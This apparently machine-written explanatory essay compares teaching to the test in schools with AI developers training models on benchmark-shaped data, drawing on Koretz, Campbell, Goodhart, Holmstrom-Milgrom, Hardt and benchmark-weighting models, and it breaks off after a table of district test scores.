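# Teaching to the test in schools as a model for training AI on benchmark-like data

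## What a test score is meant to show, in schools and in AI

Teaching to the test means preparing pupils for the topics, questions and formats of a particular exam rather than for the subject it covers. The usual complaint is that scores then rise faster than learning does. Critics now make the same complaint about AI companies. Developers know which public tests people will use to judge their models, they train with those tests in view, and the resulting scores may overstate what the models can do. How well the experience of schools applies to AI depends on what a test score is evidence of. Education researchers had worked that out in some detail before language models existed.

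### A test is a small sample

An examiner sets forty maths questions to find out how well a pupil has mastered the *domain*, meaning the whole body of knowledge or skill that the test samples. The score matters only as evidence of how the pupil would do on questions in that domain that the examiner did not ask.

A test's developers have to decide what the domain contains. In *Measuring Up*, the education researcher Daniel Koretz (2008) describes this process for eighth-grade mathematics. The developers decide how much weight to give algebra relative to geometry and whether pupils need the quadratic formula, turn those decisions into a blueprint, and write questions that sample from it.

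Koretz illustrates this with a vocabulary test. A magazine wants interns with large vocabularies and can't ask applicants about every word in English, so it picks 40. The useful words are ones like "feckless" that only some applicants know, because a word nobody knows, such as "siliculose", or everybody knows, such as "carpet", doesn't distinguish between them. Forty useful words give a reasonable estimate of the size of an applicant's vocabulary. Koretz then imagines stopping every applicant on the way to the test and teaching them the 40 words. Nearly everyone scores high, and an applicant who paid attention to the lesson beats one who has a larger vocabulary but was daydreaming.

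Suppose the domain holds 10,000 words of suitable difficulty and an applicant knows 6,000 of them. On a test of 40 words drawn at random, she should get about 24 right, or 60 percent, give or take three or so by chance. If she knows exactly 24 and the lesson teaches her the other 16, her score rises by 40 percentage points, to 100 percent. Her vocabulary grows only from 6,000 words to 6,016, an increase of 0.16 percentage points in the share of the domain she knows.

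The difference between those two figures is *score inflation*, the part of a score gain that is not matched by a gain in the domain. Nothing was wrong with the test, and the applicant does know the 16 words, but the magazine would draw the wrong conclusion about all the other words. This is why testing specialists like Koretz say that validity is a property of the conclusions drawn from a test, not of the test itself. A good statistics exam supports the conclusion that a student knows basic statistics, but gives very little support to the conclusion that she is good at mathematics.

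The way to catch inflation is an *audit test*, a second test of the same domain for which nobody specifically prepared the test-taker. Give the applicant 40 different words from the same 10,000 and she should get about 24 right again, since the lesson covered none of them. (Real audits are messier. The second test may be harder, or it may weight topics differently, or pupils may not bother to try.)

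Some tests, though, cover the whole domain they are meant to measure rather than a sample of it. A teacher who gives her class a list of words on Monday and a quiz on the same list on Friday wants to know whether the class learned the list. Teaching exactly those words is the point, and a perfect score shows that the class learned them. A charge of score inflation therefore makes sense only if someone has treated the score as evidence about a wider domain.

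A score is useful if it supports the conclusion people draw from it, which is different from whether the education gave pupils something worth having. A class that has spent the year on dull drill may get a low score on an unfamiliar test, and that score is useful because it correctly indicates a poor education. Learning the 16 new words does the applicant some good, even though it ruins the magazine's estimate. Even an accurate score would cover only part of what schools are for because, as Koretz points out, large-scale tests are bad at measuring things like the motivation to learn or the ability to work in a group.

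### Campbell's law and Goodhart's law

In 1976, the American psychologist Donald Campbell proposed a general law about quantitative indicators. The more a society uses an indicator to make decisions, he wrote, the more pressure people will feel to corrupt it, and the more it will distort the activity it was supposed to monitor. He thought achievement tests could show a good deal about what pupils know, as long as teachers taught in the ordinary way and tried to make pupils broadly capable. But once "test scores become the goal of the teaching process", he wrote, the tests lose their value as a measure of what pupils know, and the teaching suffers as well.

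One of Campbell's examples came from Texarkana, where private contractors gave extra lessons to children who had fallen behind and were paid according to each child's gain in test scores. The contractors taught the answers to questions on the final test, which most people found scandalous. They defended themselves by saying that they had agreed to raise scores on that one test and had done so. Campbell added that people still disagreed about whether it would have been acceptable to tutor the children on similar questions from other tests, and half a century later AI developers and their critics are having much the same argument.

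Opponents of school testing often cite Campbell, perhaps too confidently. A commentary from the Fordham Institute, an American education think tank, argues that he considered measuring progress essential and wanted safeguards against manipulation. This is consistent with his own text, in which he recommended outside evaluators and discussed using several imperfect indicators at once.

Goodhart's law sounds almost the same as Campbell's law, and many writers use the two names interchangeably. The economist Charles Goodhart, writing in 1975 about British monetary policy, argued that a statistical regularity tends to break down once the authorities use it for control. The popular wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", is a later paraphrase by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) remark in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's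 Law* that wider use has perhaps made the term ambiguous, and that Campbell arguably had the idea first.

*Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020) usefully distinguishes Campbell's concern, how people come to exploit a metric, from Goodhart's, how inferences about a system fail when its rules change. If a school district finds that pupils who score 70 usually cope with algebra the following year, it might make 70 the target. Teachers then start to drill for it, and a year later many pupils who scored 70 can't cope. Campbell's law is about the drilling and the pressure behind it, while Goodhart's law is about the score no longer predicting how pupils will cope with algebra, which can happen even when everybody acts in good faith.

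### Test-based accountability in American schools

Much of the evidence on score inflation comes from the United States, where politicians have repeatedly tried to improve schools through testing. *Will National Tests Improve Student Learning?*, a 1991 conference paper by Lorrie Shepard, describes the early attempts. States introduced minimum competency tests in the 1970s, and 37 states required them by 1983. That year *A Nation at Risk*, a federal report, rejected the tests on the ground that the minimum tended to become the maximum. States responded with more tests, set at a higher level.

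In 1987 a physician named John Cannell published a report showing that all 50 states claimed scores above the national average. This was possible because "average" meant the average of a norm group, a sample of pupils whom the test's publisher had examined some years earlier. If the whole country had improved since then, every state could have beaten it. In 1990 Robert Linn and two colleagues followed up by comparing the trends that states and districts announced with trends on the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal test that only a sample of pupils sits and that carries no stakes for schools. The announced gains were steeper than those on NAEP, which suggested that real improvement could not account for all of the rise.

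Shepard thought the main explanation was extensive practice on the kinds of question that appeared on the test, in exactly the same format, rather than cheating. She and others had given pupils in one large district an unfamiliar test of the same content, and the early results were consistent with this.

During the 1990s, several states, including Texas and Kentucky, used their own tests to reward and penalize schools. The No Child Left Behind Act, which became law in 2002, made test-based accountability national. It required states to test pupils in reading and mathematics every year from grade 3 to grade 8, and schools that kept missing their targets faced escalating sanctions. These were *high-stakes tests*, meaning tests whose results bring rewards or penalties for pupils, teachers or schools.

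### How developers train a language model, and how they grade it

A language model is a program that produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Its output depends on billions of numbers called parameters, and training is the process of adjusting them.

Most of the adjusting happens in *pretraining*. The developer runs an enormous amount of text through the model, much of it from the web, and changes the parameters step by step so that the model predicts the next token better. *Fine-tuning* continues the training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as questions paired with good answers. In *reinforcement learning*, the model makes its own attempts instead of imitating given answers, a scoring procedure rates them, and training makes highly rated attempts more likely. The scoring procedure may be a program that checks the final number in a maths problem,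 or another model that predicts which answer people would prefer. A developer who wants a better result on a particular test can add material that resembles it at any of these stages.

The AI counterpart of the school test is the *benchmark*, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which people use to compare models. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, the computer scientist Moritz Hardt describes the traditional recipe, which is to split the data into a training set and a test set, let model builders do anything they like with the training set, and rank the models on the test set. MMLU, for years the best known benchmark for language models, consists of 14,042 college-level multiple-choice questions. GSM8K tests multi-step arithmetic reasoning. MNIST, an older benchmark, tests whether a program can recognise handwritten digits, and current methods get about 99.87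 percent of them right.

The domain that MNIST samples is fairly clear, but the domain of a more ambitious benchmark often isn't. Raji, Bender and colleagues (2022) make this their main complaint in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*. The title comes from a Sesame Street book in which Grover visits a museum that claims to hold everything in the world. They argue that a finite set of tasks can no more represent "language understanding" in general than the museum's rooms can represent the world. Eighth-grade mathematics has a blueprint, but nobody has written down the domain of a benchmark that people read as a measure of general ability, so it is hard to say how much of a gain is inflation.

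Benchmark scores still carry high stakes. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) describes how benchmarks went from a tool for deciding which research to fund to the dominant method of evaluation, with a new best score as the main justification for a new technique. Commercial stakes came later. Hardt describes chief executives reciting their company's MMLU score to shareholders, and The Markup's *Everyone Is Judging AI by These Tests* (2024) reported experts' concern about companies that advertise scores in areas like health care and law. The scores may never have been suitable for that use. Koyejo argues in *Compass and certificate* that a benchmark score can guide research without certifying that a model is ready for a real setting, though people often confuse the two uses. This matches Koretz's point about validity, that a single score can support one conclusion but not another.

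### From copied questions to benchmark-shaped data

Statisticians used to recommend locking the test set in a vault, but machine-learning researchers, as Hardt notes, put theirs on the internet for everyone to download. This did limited harm while developers chose a model's training data by hand. Once they began to train on huge crawls of the web, test questions and answers could get into the training data by accident.

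*Contamination* means that a model's training data contains a benchmark's own questions or answers, copied or closely paraphrased. Suppose a benchmark asks how many loaves a baker has left after selling 12 of 30 and burning 5. The training data might contain that exact question, or a version in which a florist sells 12 of 30 roses and drops 5. A search for matching text would miss the florist version, but it gives away the answer just as well. Training on either version resembles the lesson on the 40 words.

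Further along the range, the training data contains no test questions, only thousands of new word problems of the same length and style, each ending in a single number. This is *benchmark-shaped data*, and the vocabulary example is less clear-cut here. An applicant who prepares for the test by studying 2,000 of the *other* 9,960 words greatly expands her vocabulary, but not if she only learns to spot the right option in a multiple-choice list. Similarly, training on the word problems may improve a model's arithmetic in general or only its handling of one kind of question, and the data's resemblance to the benchmark is not enough to determine which.

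Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt's *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (2024) uses the broadest term, *training on the test task*, for any practice that draws on knowledge of the evaluation task during training, as distinct from using the test data. The researchers found examples in developers' own technical reports from 2023 and 2024. The developers of Qwen and Olmo 1.7 included instruction data, which is usually kept for fine-tuning, in pretraining. The developers of StableLM 2 rewrote some pretraining text to look more like question answering. The developers of Gemma and Llama 3 used benchmark results to help choose between mixtures of pretraining data, so a benchmark could shape the training even if no text resembling it went in. The researchers consider these practices acceptable, or at least unavoidable, but object that they spoil comparisons between models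 whose developers used them to different degrees.

Researchers sometimes tune a model's hyperparameters, the settings chosen before training starts, by checking which ones give the best score on the test set itself. Textbooks treat this as a serious mistake. Van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, measured the damage on two small image benchmarks and three language tasks. The damage was real but often small compared with other sources of noise, and the ranking of models hardly changed. This suggests that contact with the test doesn't always ruin the score. But it is probably weak evidence about training on thousands of lookalike questions, because choosing a few settings gives a developer far less room to fit the test.

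### Who compares models with pupils

People often compare AI training with schooling, but to make different points. Gabe Goodhart, an AI architect at IBM (not the economist), says in IBM's *Beyond the leaderboard* that a model which has memorised the shape of a problem is like a student who memorises a few hundred practice questions before a standardised exam. The University of Sydney's *AI is failing Humanity's Last Exam* (2026) also accuses developers of cramming for the exam, but claims that learning for the test builds understanding in humans and not in AI. The claim about humans is too generous, because Shepard cites experiments in which pupils coached narrowly on one type of question often could not answer when the same skill was tested in a slightly different form.

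Hardt develops the comparison between school tests and AI benchmarks the furthest. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), an interview with him from October, describes benchmarks as "standardized tests" for AI that he considers fundamentally broken but fixable. In his own essay, he asks whether you would prefer a worse student who came to the exam well prepared or a better student who prepared less. Anyone who prefers the better student has to adjust for preparation, which he proposes to do by fine-tuning every model on the same task-specific data before the test, much as a school might give every student the same prep course before an exam.

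The content of the course matters, because if every applicant to the magazine got the lesson on the 40 words, nearly all of them would score 40 and the ranking would disappear. Hardt's remedy gives models equal practice at a *type* of task and leaves out the test questions. Even then, it repairs only the comparison between models, which Hardt accepts. He argues that rankings on the older image benchmarks carried over to other datasets surprisingly well, whereas the accuracy figures did not, and he regards rankings as the main thing benchmarks offer. A ranking helps a buyer choose between two models, but it doesn't show whether either is good enough for the buyer's work.

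## Theory: how pressure on a score separates it from learning

In 1951, when very little depended on test scores, E. F. Lindquist, a leading early designer of standardised achievement tests, warned that heavy use of a test would weaken its connection with the ability behind it. Schools would start to teach what the test measured and neglect the rest. Koretz (2015), in *Adapting Educational Measurement to the Demands of Test-Based Accountability*, repeats the warning and argues that this can happen without formal penalties. Researchers first measured score inflation in a district where teachers felt strong pressure to raise scores but faced no concrete sanctions. AI developers are in a similar position, since they face no formal penalty for a low MMLU score.

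### Seven ways to raise a score

Some of what teachers do under this pressure is good teaching. *Toward a framework for validating gains under high-stakes conditions* (Koretz, McCaffrey and Hamilton, 2001) suggested sorting teachers' responses by how each changes the meaning of a score gain, and Koretz's later version has seven types. He expects longer teaching hours, harder work and better methods to produce real gains, which should also show up on other tests and outside school. Cheating is simply bad, but most of the argument is about reallocation, alignment and coaching, which can produce real gains, inflation or a mixture. The last column of the table gives the nearest equivalent in AI development.

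| Response in schools | When the gain is real | Nearest act of an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Teaching more | Usually, until extra hours stop helping | Training on more text |
| Working harder | Usually, unless overwork puts pupils off learning | Staff spend longer cleaning data and fixing errors |
| Teaching more effectively | Yes | A better model design or training method |
| Reallocation | When the neglected material matters little to the domain | More training data on the benchmark's topics, less on others |
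| Alignment | On the same condition as reallocation | Collecting training data to match the benchmark's list of subjects |
| Coaching | When an unfamiliar format was hiding what pupils knew | Training on the benchmark's phrasing and answer format |
| Cheating | Never, beyond the leaked answers themselves | Knowingly training on the test questions |

Working harder fits AI training least well, because only the developers, not the model, can try harder. Although accidental contamination isn't cheating, it can inflate a score in the same way.

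*Reallocation* means moving teaching time or training effort towards what the test covers and away from what it leaves out. If a school cuts music to make room for mathematics, its pupils may be worse off, but their mathematics scores are still good evidence of how well they know mathematics. Koretz therefore sets aside reallocation between subjects and worries about reallocation within one. Suppose mathematics has four equally important topics and the test covers only two. Teachers shift time to those two, and pupils improve by 20 points on each but slip by 10 on each of the others. The score goes up by 20 points, while mastery of the whole subject goes up by only 5. If the test had left out only trivial topics, the same shift would have been an improvement.

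A developer can do this by training on more short word problems and fewer proofs. For a model, though, the boundaries between subjects are less clear. If a developer trains on more code and less poetry, the coding score is still good evidence about coding. But if people read the coding benchmark as a sign of general ability, poetry is part of the domain and neglecting it inflates the score.

*Coaching* means teaching the incidental features of a test, such as its formats, phrasing and scoring rules. One preparation book for the Massachusetts tests advised pupils to memorise common Pythagorean triples, which are whole-number side lengths of right-angled triangles, such as 3, 4 and 5. A pupil who sees short sides of 3 and 4 can then write down 5 without knowing Pythagoras's theorem. Under reallocation, a pupil who spends all year on triangles does know triangles, and the mistake is to conclude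 that she knows the rest of mathematics. After coaching, it is also wrong to conclude that she knows triangles.

Koretz makes the distinction more exact by dividing a test into performance elements, which include everything about it that affects the score. Each element has a test weight, which is how strongly the score responds to it, and an inference weight, which is how much it matters to the conclusion people want to draw. Reallocation moves effort from elements with little test weight to elements with a lot. Coaching mostly targets elements such as the multiple-choice format, which have test weight but no inference weight. So an audit test with different topics in the same format would catch reallocation but miss much of the coaching.

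Phelps (2017), in *The "Teaching to the Test" Family of Fallacies*, rejects the idea that high stakes lead to teaching to the test, which then inflates scores. He returns to Cannell's finding that every state was above average, which Cannell blamed on cheating by educators. Shepard blamed much the same pattern on practice with the test's format. The scores are misleading under either explanation, but the remedies differ. Locking up the question papers would stop the cheating, but it wouldn't stop a teacher from skipping topics that past papers suggest won't be tested.

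### Teaching to a good test

*Alignment* means matching both the test and the teaching to official curriculum standards. Many people think it makes teaching to the test harmless, because pupils who prepare for a test of important material will learn that material. Eduwonkette's blog post *Why We Should Care About Test Score Inflation* (2008) quotes Koretz's story of a school principal who angrily made this argument to an audience at Harvard. Her school was well known for high scores among its largely poor and minority pupils, and she saw nothing to worry about because the state's test measured knowledge worth having.

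Koretz calls this nonsense. "Alignment is just reallocation by another name", he writes. He agrees that schools should spend their time on valuable material, not trivia. But if they make room for it by cutting other valuable material, scores will still inflate.

*What Does Educational Testing Really Tell Us?* (Eduwonkette, 2008) gives two reasons why aligning a test with the standards doesn't prevent score inflation. The test can cover only a small part of the standards, and that part is fairly predictable, so teachers can guess which topics and question styles will come up. Closer alignment may even make the problem worse by drawing attention to the particular way one state's test presents a skill. Kentucky's test followed the state's standards, yet researchers found some of the most serious score inflation on record there.

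Eduwonkette was answering Kevin Carey, who had argued that a gap between state and national test results only reflects the tests' different standards. He has a point, because if a state decides that its pupils don't need a topic on the national test, their ignorance of it isn't inflation for the state. But the state can't decide how others interpret the score. Koretz imagines an employer in the Virginia suburbs of Washington who hires school leavers from Virginia, Maryland and the District of Columbia. The employer would hardly expect them to be good at different kinds of mathematics because their schools followed different standards. Carey's argument also doesn't address material that is in the state's own standards but never appears on its test.

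The principal's defence holds for a test that covers everything people want taught. The economist Eric Hanushek suggested approximating such a test by giving each pupil a random selection from a bank of questions large enough to cover all the relevant material. Schools could even publish the bank in advance. In the vocabulary example, this would mean giving the applicants all 10,000 words instead of 40, and anyone who learned the whole list would have the vocabulary the magazine wants. But ten thousand word problems of the same type would still encourage coaching, so the questions would have to vary, and Koretz worries that nobody has established how much or in what ways.

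AI developers can use the same defence when a buyer's needs are narrow. If a company wants a model only to sort its invoices, it should welcome the developer training the model on thousands of its old invoices. The defence is much weaker when a developer trains a model on a few hundred competition problems that people treat as a measure of mathematical ability.

### A teacher with two tasks

Koretz explains what happens to a score when people reallocate their effort. Economists model when people will reallocate it, using a *principal*, who wants work done, and an *agent*, who does it. The principal can't observe the agent's effort directly and has to pay according to an imperfect measure. In the standard version, the agent has one task, so a stronger reward produces more work but also exposes the agent to more risk. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) gives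 the agent several tasks and opens with the controversy over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores.

In their teacher example, basic skills and higher-order thinking are separate tasks, and the test picks up only the basic skills, with a random error of variance $\sigma^2$. The school pays a fixed wage plus an amount $\alpha$ for each unit of measured basic skills. Let $B_1$ be what the school gains from one more unit of effort on basic skills, and $B_2$ what it gains from one more unit on higher-order thinking. $C_{11}$ and $C_{22}$ are the rates at which each task becomes more burdensome as the teacher does more of it, and $C_{12}$ is the rate at which more of one task makes the other more burdensome. Finally, $r$ is the teacher's dislike of risk. If the teacher is to do some of both, the best reward is

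$$\alpha = \frac{B_1 - B_2\,C_{12}/C_{22}}{1 + r\sigma^2\left(C_{11} - C_{12}^2/C_{22}\right)}$$

The ratio $C_{12}/C_{22}$ is the amount of higher-order teaching that the teacher drops for each extra unit of basic skills, so the numerator is the value of that extra unit minus the value of the higher-order teaching it displaces. If basic skills are worth 3 per unit, higher-order thinking is worth 4, and each unit of basic skills displaces half a unit of higher-order thinking, the numerator is 1 instead of 3. The denominator reduces the reward further if the test is noisy and the teacher dislikes risk. If work on basic skills instead makes higher-order thinking easier to teach, $C_{12}$ is negative, and the school should reward test scores more strongly than it would if basic skills were the only task.

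The extreme case is a fixed timetable, in which every hour spent on one task is taken from the other. Any reward for one task then leads the agent to spend all their time on it. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that if the unmeasured task is essential, the best contract is a fixed wage with no bonus, even for an agent who doesn't mind risk. Their example is a homeowner who can measure a building contractor's punctuality but not their courtesy or attention to detail. The proof assumes that people will do a certain amount of work without a bonus, which seems fair for most teachers. If they wouldn't, a fixed wage would produce no work on either task.

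In his Nobel lecture, *Pay for Performance and Beyond*, Holmström (2016) listed teaching to the test among incentive scandals that also included the fake performance figures at Wells Fargo. He noted that a task can be encouraged by paying more for it or by paying less for competing tasks. If nobody can measure the task, only the second is possible. Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest dividing the work, so that one teacher handles basic skills and earns a bonus for results while a colleague on a fixed salary teaches the rest.

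A small example shows how much the competition between tasks matters. Let $a_1$ be the effort put into general teaching and $a_2$ the effort put into drill. Each unit of general teaching raises both tested and untested skill by 1. Each unit of drill raises the test score by 1.5 and does nothing else. The score gain is then $a_1 + 1.5a_2$, and the gain on an audit test is just $a_1$. The school's reward equals the score gain.

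Suppose first that the two activities have separate costs, $\tfrac12(a_1^2 + a_2^2)$. The school increases each activity until one more unit costs as much as it earns, which gives $a_1 = 1$ and $a_2 = 1.5$. The score rises by $1 + 1.5 \times 1.5 = 3.25$, and the audit test rises by 1.

Now suppose that both activities share one timetable, so the cost is $\tfrac12(a_1 + a_2)^2$. Another hour adds the same cost whichever activity it goes to, but an hour of drill adds 1.5 to the score and an hour of general teaching adds 1. The school therefore puts all its effort into drill, with $a_1 = 0$ and $a_2 = 1.5$. The score rises by 2.25, and the result on the audit test doesn't change.

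The score overstates the real gain by 2.25 in both cases, though pupils learned something in only one. The gap between the two tests is therefore not enough to tell the cases apart, and it helps to check whether the audit score rose. If the teachers would have done some general teaching anyway, the result under a shared timetable is even worse, because drill replaces that teaching and the audit score falls.

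Most real cases probably lie between these two. If the cost is $\tfrac12(a_1^2 + a_2^2) + \rho a_1 a_2$, then $\rho = 0$ gives separate costs and $\rho = 1$ gives the shared timetable. At $\rho = \tfrac12$ the audit test still gains a third of a point. By $\rho = \tfrac23$ general teaching has disappeared, so even partial competition can eliminate it. An AI developer may not face anything like a school's fixed timetable, since it can buy more computing power.

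### How much should each benchmark question count?

Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues (2026), in *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance*, apply the multitask model to AI benchmarks. A benchmark designer takes the place of the school, and an AI lab takes the place of the teacher. Benchmarks usually report a plain average over their questions, or *items*, which treats every item as equally valuable. Haupt and colleagues ask what weights the designer should use instead, given that the lab will respond to them. Their model has these parts:

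- $a$ is the list of the lab's efforts on different activities, such as pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.
- $y$ is the list of the model's results on the items.
- $A$ is a matrix with one row for each item and one column for each activity. Each entry is the amount by which a unit of the activity raises the result on the item.
- $C$ is a matrix of costs. The lab's total cost is $\tfrac12 a^\top C a$, so each activity gets more expensive as the lab does more of it, and activities can compete as they did in the timetable.
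- $\varepsilon$ is random error that averages zero, and $\Sigma$ is the matrix of its variances and covariances.
- $v$ is the list of weights that the designer puts on the items, and $w$ is the list of what each item is worth to society.
- $r$ is the lab's dislike of risk.

The results are $y = Aa + \varepsilon$. The published score is $v^\top y$, which is shorthand for multiplying each result by its weight and adding them up. The lab chooses its effort to maximise

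$$v^\top A a - \tfrac12 a^\top C a - \tfrac{r}{2}\, v^\top \Sigma v$$

which is its expected score, minus the cost of the effort, minus a penalty for the risk that the score comes out badly by chance. The penalty doesn't depend on effort. Setting the derivative with respect to $a$ to zero gives $A^\top v = Ca$, and therefore

$$a^* = C^{-1}A^\top v$$

The lab puts most effort into activities that are easy and raise heavily weighted items. The expected results are then $Aa^* = Mv$, where $M = AC^{-1}A^\top$ measures how easily the lab can raise the items. The entry of $M$ for two items is large when some easy activity raises both.

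The designer knows how the lab will respond and chooses the weights to maximise the value to society, minus the lab's costs and the burden of risk:

$$w^\top M v - \tfrac12 v^\top M v - \tfrac{r}{2}\, v^\top \Sigma v$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $v$ to zero gives $Mw = Mv + r\Sigma v$, and so

$$v^* = (M + r\Sigma)^{-1} M w$$

The designer should start from what each item is worth, then reduce its weight if the item is hard to improve or its results are noisy. For a single item with worth $w$, improvability $x$ and error variance $s$, the formula becomes $v^* = \frac{x}{x + rs}\,w$. An item worth 1, with $x = 3$ and $rs = 1$, gets a weight of 0.75. If the noise term $rs$ rises to 9, the weight drops to 0.25.

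The drill example fits this formula when the costs are separate. Take the public test and the audit test as two items, so that the rows of $M$ are $(3.25, 1)$ and $(1, 1)$. A weight of 1 on the public test and 0 on the audit test gives the gains of 3.25 and 1 from before. Now suppose that society cares only about the audit test. If there is no noise, the designer should put all the weight on the audit test. If only the public test is available, the best weight is $1/3.25$, or about 0.31, because most of the effort it buys is drill. And if both are available but the audit test has a noise term of 1, the best weights are about 0.18 on the public test and 0.41 on the audit test. The public test gets some weight despite being worthless in itself, since rewarding it still buys a bit of general teaching. (A fully shared timetable falls outside the formula, because $C$ then has no inverse.)

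The model has no separate term for score inflation. Society's benefit is $w^\top y$, so an extra right answer counts the same whether training gave the AI a skill or a trick. Inflation matters only if another item tests the neglected skill, as the audit test does here, or if the designer gives low weight in $w$ to items that are easy to drill.

The basic version also has only one lab. In an extension where two labs compete for a prize, the formula has the same form, but a different number replaces $r$. This number is negative when the prize is large compared with the noise. The designer should then favour noisy items, because they weaken the competition that would otherwise make both labs spend too much.

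Haupt and colleagues then audited a standard collection of multiple-choice questions that includes MMLU. To find out which kind of training improves results on each item, they used a family of published 4-billion-parameter models whose training differed in one respect at a time: the amount of pretraining, the number of fine-tuning examples or the amount of reinforcement learning. They estimated how much each kind of training raised the probability of a right answer and what that improvement cost. Fine-tuning was the cheapest way to improve 50.3 percent of the items, reinforcement learning 35.4 percent and pretraining 14.3 percent. The median cost of a full improvement, from certainly wrong to certainly right, was 8,500 dollars for items where fine-tuning was cheapest and 250,000 dollars for those where pretraining was cheapest. This is consistent with their concern that a plain average encourages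 labs to focus on whatever fine-tuning can fix.

The kind of training that worked best doesn't seem to depend on the subject of the question. Fine-tuning was the most efficient way to improve an item on theories of public relations and another on tricks with trained dogs, yet the fine-tuning data consisted entirely of mathematics problems. It's hard to see how these could have taught the model about dogs. Perhaps the model got better at answering questions in general, which would be closer to coaching than to teaching. Or the estimate may be noise. The dog item ranked 1,489th out of nearly 15,000 for how efficiently it could be improved, but its plausible range was 194th to 13,373rd. The range for the public relations item was much narrower, from 1,270th to 1,790th, so noise is a less convincing explanation there.

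The audit also estimated the noise in each item by comparing copies of a much smaller model, trained identically except for their random starting points. After an adjustment for difficulty, HellaSwag, a benchmark that asks for the most plausible ending to a passage, was about three times as noisy as MMLU. Haupt and colleagues estimated the value of each item from a survey of 1,500 workers about which tasks they wanted AI to do or help with. By this standard, general-knowledge items were valued above all the mathematics items. A survey of scientists might well have given the opposite result, and Haupt and colleagues acknowledge that workers' preferences are only part of social welfare.

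All these models are several orders of magnitude smaller than the leading ones, and the estimates of cost and noise come from different model families. Haupt and colleagues also did not calculate $v^*$ for the benchmarks, which would have required an estimate of the labs' risk aversion. For the question of teaching to the test, the main limitation is that they measured how easily training raises the result on an item but not whether the gain carries over to other tasks, and an easy gain may still reflect real learning.

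### One test to reward and another to measure

Test makers usually check what scores mean when little depends on them. Ho and Polikoff (2025), in *Test-Based Accountability in K–12 Education*, consider that evidence inadequate once schools face consequences, and they want designers to plan for those consequences from the start. The economist Derek Neal (2013) goes further in *The Consequences of Using One Assessment System To Pursue Two Objectives* and argues that no single testing system can both measure pupils reliably and give teachers good incentives.

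His argument starts with what test makers must do to compare scores over time. Suppose Chicago wants to know whether its fifth-graders were better at mathematics in 2012 than in 2011. If the two tests share no questions, and none were tried out beforehand, a higher average in 2012 might only mean that the test was easier. Test makers therefore repeat some questions, often a fifth of the test or more, or try new ones out in advance. They are also supposed to choose repeated questions that represent the whole test, and to keep to formats that have worked well before. This is good practice when nothing depends on the results, but when teachers' careers depend on them, teachers can use last year's test as an excellent guide to this year's.

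Neal's most striking evidence comes from the American exam for certified public accountants. In 2005 slightly more than 40 percent of candidates passed its regulation section. By 2010 more than half did, although the section had hardly changed. In 2011 the accountants' institute changed the computer format without significantly changing the content, and the pass rate fell by more than a tenth in a year. The institute said the standard for passing had stayed the same. Accounting courses can't have got that much worse so quickly, so Neal concludes that candidates had been learning the old format from test-preparation companies. He is probably right, although part of the fall may have come from stronger candidates hurrying to take the old version before it disappeared.

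He doesn't think coaching spoils every use of a test. Applicants to American graduate schools spend time and money on tricks for the entrance exam, but if the better applicants find the tricks no harder to learn, the exam still ranks them correctly. Hardt's defence of benchmark rankings depends on a similar assumption about models. But if the aim is to make teachers teach well, ranking them correctly is not enough, because their pupils still lose the lesson time spent on tricks.

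Neal therefore proposes two testing systems. One would be a conventional test with low stakes, stable enough to show whether pupils are improving from year to year. The other would determine teachers' rewards, with new questions every time and no predictable format. Scores on the second test would not be comparable between years, but the authorities would only need to rank pupils who had started from a similar level and see which teachers' pupils ranked higher. Neal accepts that the ranks might be less reliable for each pupil, though much of the error should average out across a teacher's pupils.

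This also changes how to build Hanushek's question bank. If its makers tried out every question first and kept only those in approved formats, Neal expects coaching companies would soon work out the rules behind the questions. He would prefer that the writers experiment with formats and skip the trials, even though the scores would then have no common scale.

In AI, an independent group could do something similar by ranking each new generation of models on fresh tasks in changing formats, while tracking progress over the years on a fixed private set. Keeping the stakes low on the fixed set would be difficult. The stakes are low on NAEP partly because it doesn't report results for individual schools, whereas each AI model would get its own score, and its developer could advertise a good one if buyers trusted the benchmark.

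## Second tests: do pupils' gains appear on another exam?

Suppose a state's pupils gain 20 points on the test that determines their schools' ratings and 5 points on an audit test with the same scale. The share of the 20-point gain that was real could still differ from a quarter, for several reasons.

The two tests may cover different material. If half of the first test is about fractions and the audit test has none, pupils who spent the year on fractions will gain little on the audit, even though they learned some mathematics.

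Pupils may also put little effort into a test that doesn't count. This lowers their audit scores, but it doesn't necessarily distort the gain. If low effort lowers their scores by 10 points every year, the loss cancels out when a researcher subtracts one year's average from another's. A change in effort, however, can distort the gain. Education Week (1994) reported that an official in Kentucky attributed part of the twelfth-graders' improvement on the state's own test to "a big change in motivation". Such a gain may not appear on another test.

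A district's average score can fall because poorer families move in, or rise because schools stop testing their weakest pupils. Commercial tests also use norm groups from different years, so the same pupils can look better on the test with the older norms.

### A district that changed its test

Koretz, Linn and colleagues (1991), in *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement*, tried to address all of these problems in one large, poor urban district, the one where teachers felt strong pressure to raise scores but faced no concrete sanctions. The researchers promised not to identify the district or its tests. Another district had withdrawn a few weeks before testing because it feared political trouble if it were named.

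Until the spring of 1986, the district used a commercial multiple-choice test that the researchers call Test C. It then switched to a similar one, Test B. In 1990 the researchers gave Test C to 840 third-graders in 36 schools. By then teachers had spent four years getting used to Test B and had no reason to prepare pupils for Test C.

The table gives the median school's score in grade equivalents, where each 0.1 is a month of schooling. The national median for third-graders tested in the spring was 3.7. The two columns for Test C use the same older norms, and the last column uses newer norms comparable with Test B's.

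| Subject | Test C, 1986 | Test B, 1990 | Test C, 1990 | How far Test C was below Test B in 1990, on comparable norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 4.25 | 4.3 | 3.83 | About 6 months |
| Reading | 3.8 | 3.1 | 3.4 | No gap |
| Vocabulary | 3.8 | 3.6 | 3.4 | About 2 months |

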